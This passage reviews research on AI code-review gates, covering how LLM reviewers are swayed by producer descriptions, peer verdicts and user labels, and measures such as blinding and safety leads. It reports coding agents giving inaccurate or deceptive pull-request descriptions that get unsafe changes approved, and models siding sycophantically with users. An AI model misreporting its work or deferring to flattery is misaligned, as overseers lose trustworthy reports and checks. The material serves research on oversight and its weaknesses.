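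Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that deliberately deceptive descriptions can get unsafe changes approved, and that removing the descriptions restored detection in every affected case.

Descriptions can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions highly inconsistent with the code. Some claimed changes the agent never made. A reviewer can notice that a change is missing only if it knows the change was supposed to be there.

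### What the reviewer can't find without the request

Suppose the shop had asked the agent to retry a refund only after checking with the provider that the first one had failed. The repaired loop, which makes the key once, would no longer pay anyone twice, but it still wouldn't make that check. A reviewer that sees only the diff doesn't know what the shop asked for, so even a capable one can't report the omission.

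*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes four ways a pull request can relate to the request behind it. It can match the request exactly, leave something out, include unrelated changes, or do both. A reviewer needs the request to sort changes this way. *Intent Formalization* (2026) says that plausible code can depart from what the user wanted without any visible sign, and argues for turning the user's wishes into specifications that a program can check. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) offers some evidence that models can detect such departures. It describes a system that measures how far an agent's code has drifted from what the developer asked for, and reports strong agreement with human annotators.

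However, extra text can distract a reviewer even when all of it is true. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether eight models could find the problems that human reviewers had raised in 100 real pull requests. Its score combines detection with penalties for invented and repeated findings. The shortest prompt contained the diff, a short summary and a few basic facts. Longer prompts added related code, and the longest also included outlines of the tests. Every model scored best with the shortest prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.190 with the shortest prompt, 0.135 with related code added and 0.122 with the test outlines as well.

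Kumar recommends the leanest prompt, labelled "diff only", but it isn't a blind review because it includes a language model's summary of the main changes. Kumar credits this summary with reducing false statements by the reviewers. The result is therefore an argument against adding a lot of surrounding code, but it provides little evidence about hiding the purpose of a change. It also suggests that a summary from someone other than the producer could be useful.

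Surrounding code can help a reviewer that starts with only part of a diff. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) tested a model that started with a single fragment of a diff. Adding nearby code and similar past changes raised its main score by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue, but by only 1.16 points when it reported just the most important one. A reviewer with the whole diff already has some of the context that model lacked.

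Neither experiment tested the effect of showing the reviewer the request, but Song's did. The reviewer that knew the request scored 23.8%, compared with 28.6% for the one that didn't. When Song withheld the requirements from reviewers built on other models, the differences were mixed and weren't tested for statistical significance. But most of the planted errors were ones a reader can recognize without the request, such as a wrong fact or a program that miscounts days, so knowing the request couldn't help much and gave the reviewer more to read. Measuring how much the request helps would require planting changes that work perfectly but don't do what was requested. Until then, the case for showing it rests mainly on a logical argument, though a strong one.

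### Keeping the request and dropping the justification

The obvious compromise is to give the reviewer the specification, the diff and the test results, but not the producer's argument that the work is good. Bernstein's gate does roughly this. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes a system for agents that develop their own skills, and this system hides more. Its verifier works in a fresh session and sees the files the producer's work generated, but not the producer's conversation, reasoning or code. It works out the expected results from the task's rules and inputs, or takes them from outside sources, and then writes tests. A reviewer that has worked out the right answer depends less on the producer's explanation. In the refund case, it would start from the rule that each order gets one refund and count the payments.

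Whether the compromise works depends on who wrote the specification. If the producer drafted it, or edited it during the work, it may contain the same mistaken assumption as the code. The gate should therefore give the reviewer the request as it stood before the work began.

Plain test results can also sway a reviewer, though they seem to be less harmful than an explicit verdict. Shahriar and colleagues told models that the code had either passed its security checks before merging or been marked safe by an automated analysis. In five of the eight models, the "safe" verdict changed detection by an average of 11 percentage points from its level under a neutral prompt, while the note about passing changed it by 4.

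Neither note gave details of what the checks had covered, so the models couldn't judge how far to trust a pass. A gate can supply those details by showing the reviewer the test code, which in the refund case would reveal the gap in the agent's test. Letting the reviewer write and run its own test would be even better.

Withholding the justification loses some true information. The refund agent was right that the provider ignores requests with a duplicate key, and a reviewer who doesn't know this can't tell whether the repaired loop is safe. The gate could supply the provider's manual instead of the agent's account of it. It could also turn the agent's claims into questions, as Dhuliawala and colleagues did with their drafts, and have a reviewer answer them without seeing the description. For example, "Retries are safe" would become "What happens if the provider pays the refund but its reply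 gets lost?"

A gate could record the reviewer's findings before showing it the description, then ask whether the description matches the code. One version of Chain-of-Verification uses a similar order, answering its questions without the draft and then comparing the answers with the draft in a separate step. Checking the description against the code would catch claims about changes that the agent never made. But an assurance in the description might lead the reviewer to drop a finding about a real bug, so the comparison should be able to add findings but not delete them. If the description contains a fact that disproves a finding, the producer can point to the evidence for that fact in an appeal.

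## Experiments with several reviewers and different models

A gate can also delay showing a reviewer the other reviewers' opinions. It is harder to decide whether the gate should ever show them, because they may include a fact the reviewer lacks. Most experiments on this question have several models answer quiz questions, read one another's answers, and answer again. Quizzes are a poor substitute for code review, but their right answers are known, so researchers can count how often models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones.

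### What models do when they see each other's answers

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran five-round debates between two or three agents. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a difficult knowledge test, and a set of everyday reasoning questions called CommonsenseQA. The agents were copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, or a mixture. In some debates a separate judge, also Qwen3-32B, read the arguments and chose the final answer.

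Two-agent debates did badly. Two copies of Qwen scored 66.6% on MMLU Pro, against 66.5% for one copy alone, and 83.6% on CommonsenseQA, against 85.5%. Qwen and Llama together scored only 81.0% on CommonsenseQA. Without a judge, two-agent debates scored below the better single model in five of six cases. Three-agent debates beat it in six of eight, and three copies of Qwen reached 72.1% on MMLU Pro. But this gain may have come entirely from voting, since three agents can outvote one agent's mistake without any debate. Yao and colleagues compared the three-agent debates with a single model, not with three agents that voted without conferring.

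Adding a judge raised accuracy above the single model in every case, for example to 71.1% for two copies of Qwen on MMLU Pro. Yao and colleagues also measured "disagreement collapse", which is how often a debate that began with a disagreement and at least one right answer failed to end with the right answer. For two copies of Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 82% without a judge and 41% with one. This comparison favors the judge, because debates that ended in disagreement counted as collapses, and a judge always makes a decision. Choosing at random between the two agents' original answers would fail 50% of the time, so the judge's 41% is only a little better.

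*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tests how much debate itself contributes. Ten copies of a small model had three rounds to solve a problem, followed by a vote. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and short explanations. In another condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer and revised it. In a third, each copy read explanations of unrelated problems.

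| Model and task | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, math | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B, exam questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Debate never beat revising alone, although it used two to three and a half times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The differences for Llama could be due to chance. The largest gap, for Ministral on math, is probably misleading because reading other copies' explanations made Ministral write longer answers, and the math condition cut answers off at 350 tokens. On the exam questions, the same limit had made 82% of Ministral's answers unusable, so Bertalanič and Fortuna raised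 it there but kept it for math.

When any reviewer can block, a gate needs only one reviewer to keep reporting the double refund. The more relevant measure from this experiment is therefore how often at least one of the ten Qwen copies had the right answer. On the math problems, this was 39.7% of the time after the first round. After two rounds of revision, it rose to 70.3% when the copies worked alone, but only to 64.5% when they debated.

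Showing each copy fewer answers reduced conformity only slightly. Qwen copies that read two other copies' answers to a math problem gave the previous round's most common answer 69% of the time, compared with 73% for copies that read nine. In a preliminary run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 95%. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that conformity may grow with model size, but a stronger model is also right more often, so its copies would agree more even if they didn't influence each other.

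### What anonymity can fix

A reviewer might give in to another reviewer because of the content of a statement or because the statement came from someone else. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, built a model to separate these two causes. Each agent in the model holds some amount of belief in each possible answer. After each round, it adds one weight to its belief in its own last answer and another to its belief in its peer's, then picks an answer with probability proportional to the updated beliefs.

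Suppose the second reviewer of the refund change has 5 units of belief in blocking it and 3 in passing it. It votes to block, and the first reviewer votes to pass. If the second reviewer gives its own verdict a weight of 1 and the other verdict a weight of 3, the totals are 6 and 6, so it has a 50% chance of switching, even though it had better reasons to block and has learned nothing new about the code. If it couldn't tell which verdict was its own, it would have to weight them equally, at 2 each. The totals would then be 7 for blocking and 5 for passing, and the chance of switching would drop to 42%.

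The Identity Bias Coefficient measures this difference. When two agents disagree, it takes the probability that an agent adopts its peer's answer and subtracts the probability that it keeps its own. In the example, this gives 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 with labels and 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.17 without them, after rounding. The coefficient is the first figure minus the second, or 0.17. A positive value means the labels shift an agent toward its peer's answer, and a negative value means they shift it toward its own.

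Choi and colleagues measured this for five models on four sets of questions, in groups of five agents that each saw one peer's answer. The ordinary prompt told the agent which answer was its own. The anonymous prompt listed both answers in random order without saying whose they were. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and highest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, at 0.58. When this model disagreed with its peer under the ordinary prompt, it adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Under the anonymous prompt, it adopted the peer's answer 51% of the time and kept its own 49% of the time.

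Anonymity made the agents more even-handed but left their accuracy largely unchanged. This makes sense for copies of one model, because an agent's own answer and its peer's are equally likely to be right, so on average it doesn't matter which gets more weight. Choi and colleagues prove a version of this for their mathematical model. In a gate whose reviewers differ in skill, the weights would matter, and anonymity could do harm by making a weak reviewer give its own answer as much weight as a stronger reviewer's. The researchers also gave one agent the role of a doctor, but it was no more accurate than a general assistant, so the experiment didn't test this risk.

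It is also unclear how the bias changes in larger groups. The paper's main text warns that it can grow with the number of peers, but the appendix reports a lower coefficient on all four sets of questions when Qwen2.5-7B saw four peers instead of one.

Removing the labels leaves the other reviewer's answer visible, and seeing that answer may cause most of the conformity. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six models answer multiple-choice questions, inserted some text, and asked again. In the main conditions, the text stated the same wrong answer six times, and only the supposed speaker differed.

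| Inserted text | Right answers changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models responded mostly to the statement itself and less to its source. Attributing it to an expert panel added 13 percentage points to the effect, but attributing it to numbered people made it less persuasive than giving no source. The models didn't follow just any text, since they changed only 15% of their right answers when the text named an option that didn't exist. They also followed good advice, correcting 63% of their wrong answers when the six lines gave the right one.

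These results are compatible with the effect of labels that Choi and colleagues found, because the two experiments removed different information. Hu and Qu always reminded the model of its own first answer and varied only who had supposedly made the other statements. Choi and colleagues hid which answer was the agent's own, and Qwen2.5-32B still switched to its peer's answer about half the time. So to prevent conformity, a gate has to withhold the first reviewer's verdict, such as "approved", which matters more than deleting the reviewer's name.

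Repeating a wrong claim can also sway a model. In a smaller test with two of the models, Hu and Qu compared one wrong line repeated six times with the same claim from six different people. The repeated line overturned 75% of right answers, and the six people overturned 63%. A program that collects reviews should therefore merge duplicates before another model reads them, because that model may treat three copies of one mistaken comment as three pieces of evidence. Asking a reviewer how sure it is won't reveal that it has given in, because models that switched gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 92%.

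The size of these effects probably won't carry over to code review. The six models had at most nine billion parameters, and Hu and Qu read their answers from the probabilities of the next token, so the models could not reason before answering. The text also pushed each model toward the wrong answer it already ranked as most plausible.

### What keeping reviewers apart costs

Letting reviewers talk is useful mainly when some of them lack relevant evidence. This can happen when a gate gives them different sources so that they don't all share the same gap. Suppose one reviewer sees in the refund diff that the key changes on every attempt, and another reads in the payment provider's manual that the provider treats a new key as a new refund. Neither can report the bug alone, so a program that only counts their verdicts will release the code.

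In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with nine models. In their main task, five agents on a hiring panel chose between two candidates. All five read a briefing that favored the weaker candidate, and each also had private notes. Together, the briefing and the notes favored the stronger candidate. In each of three rounds, an agent made a public recommendation and could reveal one note. The researchers also asked each agent for a recommendation that nobody else would see.

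They counted an agent as withholding dissent if it had privately disagreed with the majority in the previous round but now publicly agreed. Their model shows how much withholding a group can afford when nearly everyone starts out wrong. Suppose an agent with the right answer speaks up. On average it wins over 0.8 of a colleague, but it also sees that everyone disagrees, and gives in itself 20% of the time. The net gain, which they call γ, is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the agent instead repeats the majority's answer, suppose it comes to believe that answer half the time, so the loss, a, is 0.5. With c as the share of agents that withhold, the right minority grows when

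(1 − c) × γ > c × a, which rearranges to c < γ / (γ + a).

Here the limit is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%. If repeating something led agents to believe it 90% of the time, the limit would fall to 40%. A group can therefore fail because its members stay quiet, or because they are so easily persuaded that a few honest objections don't help.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates from the conversations. The more a group's withholding exceeded its own limit, the less it gained from discussion compared with an immediate vote. The pattern also appeared on two of three other problem sets, and was unclear on the third. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them that the team valued agreement increased it. Forcing agents always to withhold nearly eliminated the gain. Forcing them never to withhold helped only GPT-4o-mini, one of four models in that test. The other three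 already gave the same answers in private, so they had no hidden dissent to reveal.

The models that reason before answering withheld less, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to reveal only the notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, revealed more of the decisive notes and gained more from discussion. Switching reasoning off also increased the gain, but it would be a bad idea in a code reviewer, because a code reviewer has to follow values through a program, while the hiring panel only had to count notes.

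The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start. These recoveries happened when decisive notes emerged, a process the model doesn't include. This suggests that agents need each other's evidence more than each other's opinions, but the experiment can't confirm it because agents always saw recommendations together with the notes.

A gate can separate facts from verdicts more easily than a hiring panel can. It could require each reviewer to list the facts it relied on, including those that count against its verdict, and then pass on only those facts. It could also give one extra reviewer all the sources, though Kumar's experiment with longer prompts suggests that such a reviewer might find fewer problems.

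### Whether a different model helps

A team could have a different model do the second review instead of letting copies of one model confer. Song tested this on the same 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6, in 900 review sessions under ten conditions. Claude was the reviewer in four conditions. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. The table gives F1 scores for reviews in a fresh session.

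| Reviewer | With the request | Without the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude's 28.6% wasn't close to statistical significance. Withholding the request changed the score by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these differences was tested for significance. Fourteen sessions with outside models crashed or returned unusable output, eight of them when Flash reviewed without the request. If failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing, the change becomes +0.9 for both GPT-5.4 and Flash and stays at +2.2 for Pro.

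In the clearest result, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both without the request, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), significantly fewer (p = 0.006). These figures come from a favorable set of runs, since Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors and the headline pair used the first. Still, across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and the Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

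The second model may have helped because it was better at reviewing, rather than because it was different. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in its first run, the same number as the two Claude reviews combined. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where no session failed, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). A team that replaced both Claude reviews with two GPT-5.4 reviews might therefore have gained nearly as much.

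Song can't separate the two explanations because Claude wrote all 30 pieces. In a better experiment, GPT-5.4 would write a second set, and both models would review both sets. If only skill mattered, the better reviewer would find more errors in both. If it also helped to have a different model review the work, each model would do relatively better on the other's pieces.

The overlap between reviews is slight evidence that using different models helps. Two Claude reviews had 52% of their correct findings in common on average, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4. But reviewers that find different numbers of errors also overlap less. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, the pair would have found about 64% of the errors instead of 57%, so they evidently share some blind spots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two errors that the pair had missed.

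The planted errors may also make an outside model look less useful than it is. Claude planted them, so it could presumably recognize them as errors. The worst blind spots are mistakes that a model makes without knowing, and an experiment with planted errors contains few of those. A log of a second model's reviews of real changes would be more likely to include them.

The results for code are less favorable to outside models. On the ten programs, Claude's fresh-session review had the highest score, 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the errors than Claude, but a larger share of its findings matched no planted error. On the ten tutorials, all six conditions with outside models beat all four with Claude. These comparisons are small and Song didn't test them for significance, but they give a team little reason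 to assume that an outside model will review code better.

Outside models also raise some false alarms. Song used keywords to sort these models' unmatched findings, and attributed 9% to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. A gate could check such claims automatically, by running the code or looking up the tool, before letting them block anything.

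Changing the instructions may provide some of the same variety as changing the model. In a small security audit of two programming libraries, three models each reviewed the code as an attacker, a defender and a designer. Findings overlapped by 23% when one model reviewed in two different roles, and by 15% when two models reviewed in the same role. This is mildly encouraging for Loki Mode, whose reviewers share a model but have different specialties. However, nobody checked whether the findings were real, so some of the variety may come from false alarms.

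Song also reanalyzed older results from ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 model responses, 649 of them faulty. When a review from another model replaced one of two reviews from the same model, the share of errors found changed by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. The older models only had to mark each response as right or wrong, so the reanalysis neither supports nor contradicts the main result.

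### Apart first, then together

Reviewers should always do their first review separately, because a gate can show them each other's comments later but can't make them forget those comments. Reviewers with the same evidence can remain separate after that, since the debate experiments give little reason to expect that discussion would help. Reviewers with different evidence should exchange it, but only after the gate has stored their findings.

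In the refund case, the program would then send both reviewers two statements, that the key changes on every attempt and that the provider treats a new key as a new refund. It would leave out the verdicts, the reviewers' names and how many of them agreed. Each reviewer could add findings based on the new facts, but would need evidence to withdraw one. If the reviewers still disagreed, a test with a lost reply would settle the matter better than another round of discussion.

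A team that can run only one review should choose the model that finds the most known bugs in the team's code, even if the same model wrote the change, provided that the review runs in a fresh session. A team that can run two should probably use two different strong models, since the mixed pair did at least as well as either same-model pair in Song's study. A much weaker second model is hard to justify just because it is different.

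Nobody seems to have tested this order on code. A team could test it by planting bugs that a reviewer can recognize only by seeing two sources, like the double refund, and giving each of two reviewers one source. Some pairs would exchange only facts after their first review, and others would exchange verdicts as well. The team would then count the bugs that at least one reviewer still reported at the end, and the false alarms.

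## Tests of measures against sycophancy

Besides hiding some claims from the reviewer, a gate's designer can try to change how the reviewer responds to the claims it sees. The designer can instruct the reviewer not to defer, appoint an agent to object, make one agent responsible for the outcome, or train the reviewer's model to resist. All of these are likely to produce more objections, which will catch more defects even if the reviewer is no better at recognizing them.

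### More objections or better judgment

Suppose a team reviews 100 changes, 20 defective and 80 sound, and then tries three measures against sycophancy. A hit is a defective change that the reviewer rejects.

| Reviewer | Hits, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any measure | 10 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Same judgment, but objects on weaker suspicion | 15 | 22 | 1.3 |
| Also rejects a random half of what it would have passed | 15 | 44 | 0.5 |
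| Better judgment | 15 | 8 | 2.0 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which Cai and colleagues used to analyze the effect of explanations. The theory assumes that the reviewer is more or less suspicious of every change and rejects those above a cutoff. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound changes and another, centered higher, for defective ones. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Before any measure is applied, the rates are 50% and 10%, so d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.3.

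All three measures catch 15 defects, so a test with only defective changes can't distinguish them. Objecting on weaker suspicion lowers the cutoff without changing d′, while random objections reduce d′.

A lower cutoff can still be worthwhile. If a missed defect loses the team 100 hours and a false alarm loses two, the lower cutoff reduces the total loss from 1,016 hours to 544. Even the random objections reduce it to 588. But a team can get the same effect by blocking on weaker findings, without paying for another agent. If a missed defect loses only one hour and a false alarm still loses two, the lower cutoff raises the total loss from 26 hours to 49.

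### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest measure to add is an extra sentence in the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested such sentences on 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over how soon to wash the dishes. Every prompt contained both parties' accounts in full and asked the model to choose a side. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed between prompts, so the labels' effect on the model's choice measured how much it favored the user.

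Christian and Mazor measured this favoritism in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing one party to that of choosing the other. Making a party the user instead of the opponent raised that party's log-odds by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. For a model that would otherwise be evenly split, a shift of 9.3 means it sides with a party 99.1% of the time when that party is the user and 0.9% of the time when that party is the opponent.

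Qwen's bias stayed above 11 whether the prompt told it not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. The last two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic gave it a bias of 5.9 against the user. A code reviewer with the same instruction might start rejecting changes just because the producer vouches for them.

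In a second experiment, the models made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor compared each answer with the one the model gave when the prompt didn't mention race or gender. With no instruction, GPT-4.1's answers differed from the blinded ones by an average of 3.9 in log-odds. The difference rose to 4.6 when the prompt told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.2 when it asked what the model would have decided without knowing them. It was 7.3 when they put a redacted version into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. The instructions partly reduced the average bias between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blinded ones. Qwen showed the same pattern.

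This is a good reason for a gate not to show a reviewer the description and then tell the reviewer to ignore it. Adding a cleaned-up version below the original probably wouldn't help either. Instructions have also done little when the pressure comes from other agents. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), encouraging debating agents to put correctness before agreement didn't reduce how often they changed right answers to wrong ones.

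### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Christian and Mazor's alternative, self-blinding, gives the model an answer from a copy of itself. The copy receives the same two accounts in a fresh context, but with labels such as "Person D's side" that don't reveal which party is the user. The original model then receives the copy's choice and makes the final decision.

GPT-4.1 followed the copy 79% of the time. The bias toward the user became much smaller than under any instruction alone, but it was still statistically significant in every condition. Christian and Mazor plot what remained without stating its size. How often the models followed the copy gives some idea of it: GPT-4.1 did so 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. (The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which can't be right if the other two figures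 are, because an average can't be lower than both of its parts.)

Christian and Mazor call this remaining sycophancy partly intentional. The models had instructions to be impartial and could see an unbiased answer, yet they overruled it more often when that helped the user. "Intentional" may be too strong, because the original labels were still in the conversation, and whatever biased the model's first answer could also have biased its final one. A model that gives some weight to the copy's answer and some to its own biased leaning would produce the same pattern without any plan to please the user. The models also answered in one word, so there was no reasoning to examine for a motive. But a program can record every time a model overrules its blinded copy, which makes the bias much easier to notice.

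The models rarely made good use of a copy on their own. When Christian and Mazor provided a tool for calling one, Qwen almost never used it in the disputes. GPT-4.1 used it roughly 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the instruction, and most often when nobody had asked it to be impartial. The requests often left out information that the copy needed. A gate doesn't have to rely on the reviewer to call a copy, because the program can start the blind session itself and treat the blind verdict as final.

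The experiment measures whether a label changes the verdict. It can't measure whether the verdict is correct, or be used to calculate d′, because the disputes had no right answers.

### Appointing a devil's advocate

Loki Mode adds a devil's advocate whenever its three quality reviewers all pass a change. The idea is that unanimous approval may come from deference or a shared blind spot, and an agent told to disagree is less likely to go along with it. Because this agent joins only after everyone has approved, it can add a rejection but never remove one, so correct rejections and false alarms can both rise but not fall. Whether judgment improves depends on how much more often the agent objects to defective changes than to sound ones.

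Research on human groups gives some reason to doubt the value of an assigned devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that a devil's advocate can improve a group's decisions. But people who have to argue for something they don't believe tend to be less persuasive, their objections can be superficial, and colleagues may come to dislike them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an appointed advocate often has no real dissenting view and can't represent the doubts of members who stay silent.

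Both teams also ran experiments in which an AI raised objections. Lee and colleagues put 96 people into groups of three seniors and one junior. The AI's counterarguments made the discussion more flexible and the participants more satisfied, but Lee and colleagues studied safety, engagement, satisfaction and workload, not whether the groups decided correctly. Han and Martelaro had 45 design students revise a proposal. Students who faced an AI's objections improved their proposals more than students who only reflected on their work, but so did students who only read written steps for thinking through the same conflicts. A good checklist may therefore provide some of the benefit of an opponent.

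Insincerity is a problem even for an AI reviewer, which doesn't have to worry about being disliked. A sincere reviewer objects because something in the work looked wrong, so the objection is evidence of a defect. If the reviewer objects to 50% of defective changes and 10% of sound ones, an objection multiplies the odds of a defect by five. An agent told to object might object to 90% of defective changes and 60% of sound ones, so its objection would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The gate should judge the evidence this agent gives and put little weight on the fact that it objected.

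The closest test with AI reviewers supports this. Qiu and Gill tested the addition of a critic on the 100 real pull requests of SWE-PRBench. The critic checked whether the reviewer's findings were real and whether the reviewer had missed any problems. Every reviewer and critic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.2 matched their comments to those of human reviewers.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
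| Two separate reviewers | 0.503 |
| Three separate reviewers and an agent that combines their reviews | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic with rules about evidence | 0.533 |

The plain critic made the reviews worse. Sometimes it gave in, as with the real bug that disappeared from the final review. In another case, the reviewer reported one real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added a speculative bug. GPT-5.2 classified three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

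Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts. The critic had to agree, disagree by citing code, or raise a concern that it couldn't yet support with code. The reviewer had to answer such a concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the bug. Under this rule, a reviewer that had approved the refund change couldn't dismiss a concern about the key by repeating that retries are safe. It would have to cite the line that creates the key, and that line confirms the bug.

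F1 falls if extra comments are mostly wrong, so the rise to 0.533 is slight evidence of better judgment rather than just more objections. However, Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on this benchmark and scored them on the same 100 pull requests, so some of the gain may not carry over to other pull requests. They report no significance test, and their main results don't separate hits from false alarms.

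They also measured whether the plain reviewer and critic improved the code. On 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the producer solved 87% with both agents and 77% with a reviewer alone. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.2% with both and 71.6% with no review, but used about four and a half times as many tokens with both. In one of the SWE-bench failures, the reviewer asked about a situation outside the task and the critic let the question stand. The producer added code to handle that situation, and the patch failed its tests. A false alarm can therefore delay a sound change, or break the code if the producer tries to satisfy it.

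### The origin of the 30% claim

Loki Mode's rules contain a more optimistic figure: "Blind review + Devil's Advocate reduces false positives by 30%". The cited source is *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025), but that paper tested neither blind review nor a devil's advocate, and it didn't measure false positives.

CONSENSAGENT is a method for debates between models that answer questions. Each model first answers alone, with an explanation and a confidence score, then reads the others' answers and may revise its own. Meanwhile, a program looks for three signs of trouble:

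- most of the models repeat their answers without reaching agreement
- most of them swap answers
- models adopt another's answer along with a nearly identical explanation

If it finds one, a specially trained version of GPT-4o rewrites the question, and the debate continues with the new wording. The program then chooses a final answer, favoring confident answers that models have held since the start.

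Pitre and colleagues tested this on six sets of questions, including arithmetic, trivia and family relationships. With three GPT models, accuracy on a task about listing books was 74%, up from 60% in an ordinary debate with a judge, but accuracy on trivia fell from 60% to 55%. Much of the improvement seems to come from the rewriting, since removing that step usually reduced accuracy most. In one puzzle, Wayne and Johanna each have a son called Matthew, and the question is how Johanna is related to Wayne's father. The rewritten version states that Wayne is Johanna's husband, which leaves the debaters only the last step.

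The 30% may come from the paper's finding that sycophancy fell by 7% to 30%. Pitre and colleagues measured sycophancy mainly by counting copied answers and explanations. They acknowledge that debates ended sooner after a rewrite, which left fewer chances to copy.

The claim doesn't fit Loki Mode's own procedure either, because an agent that joins only after unanimous approval can't remove a false alarm. If "false positives" means defective code that wrongly passes, the claim at least makes sense, but Pitre and colleagues didn't measure that. A team that adopts the devil's advocate should therefore expect more false alarms until its own records show otherwise.

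### Making one agent responsible

A reviewer may also let a defect through because it assumes someone else is responsible for it. This isn't sycophancy, since the reviewer isn't following anyone's claim, but it leads to the same wrong approval. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams that ran on five Claude models.

In the main task, the agents wrote a program to select intensive-care patients for treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to meet both requirements. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients selected for treatment. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders. In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend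 news articles, and the safety score was the share of recommendations that weren't misinformation.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to bring the teams up to the single agent's score. They had every coder's work reviewed by a dedicated reviewer, by other coders or by the manager. Reviewers got either ordinary instructions or instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap. Making every coder personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

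Two other measures did better. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and authorized to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table shows gains over the ordinary team in percentage points, averaged across the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
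| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

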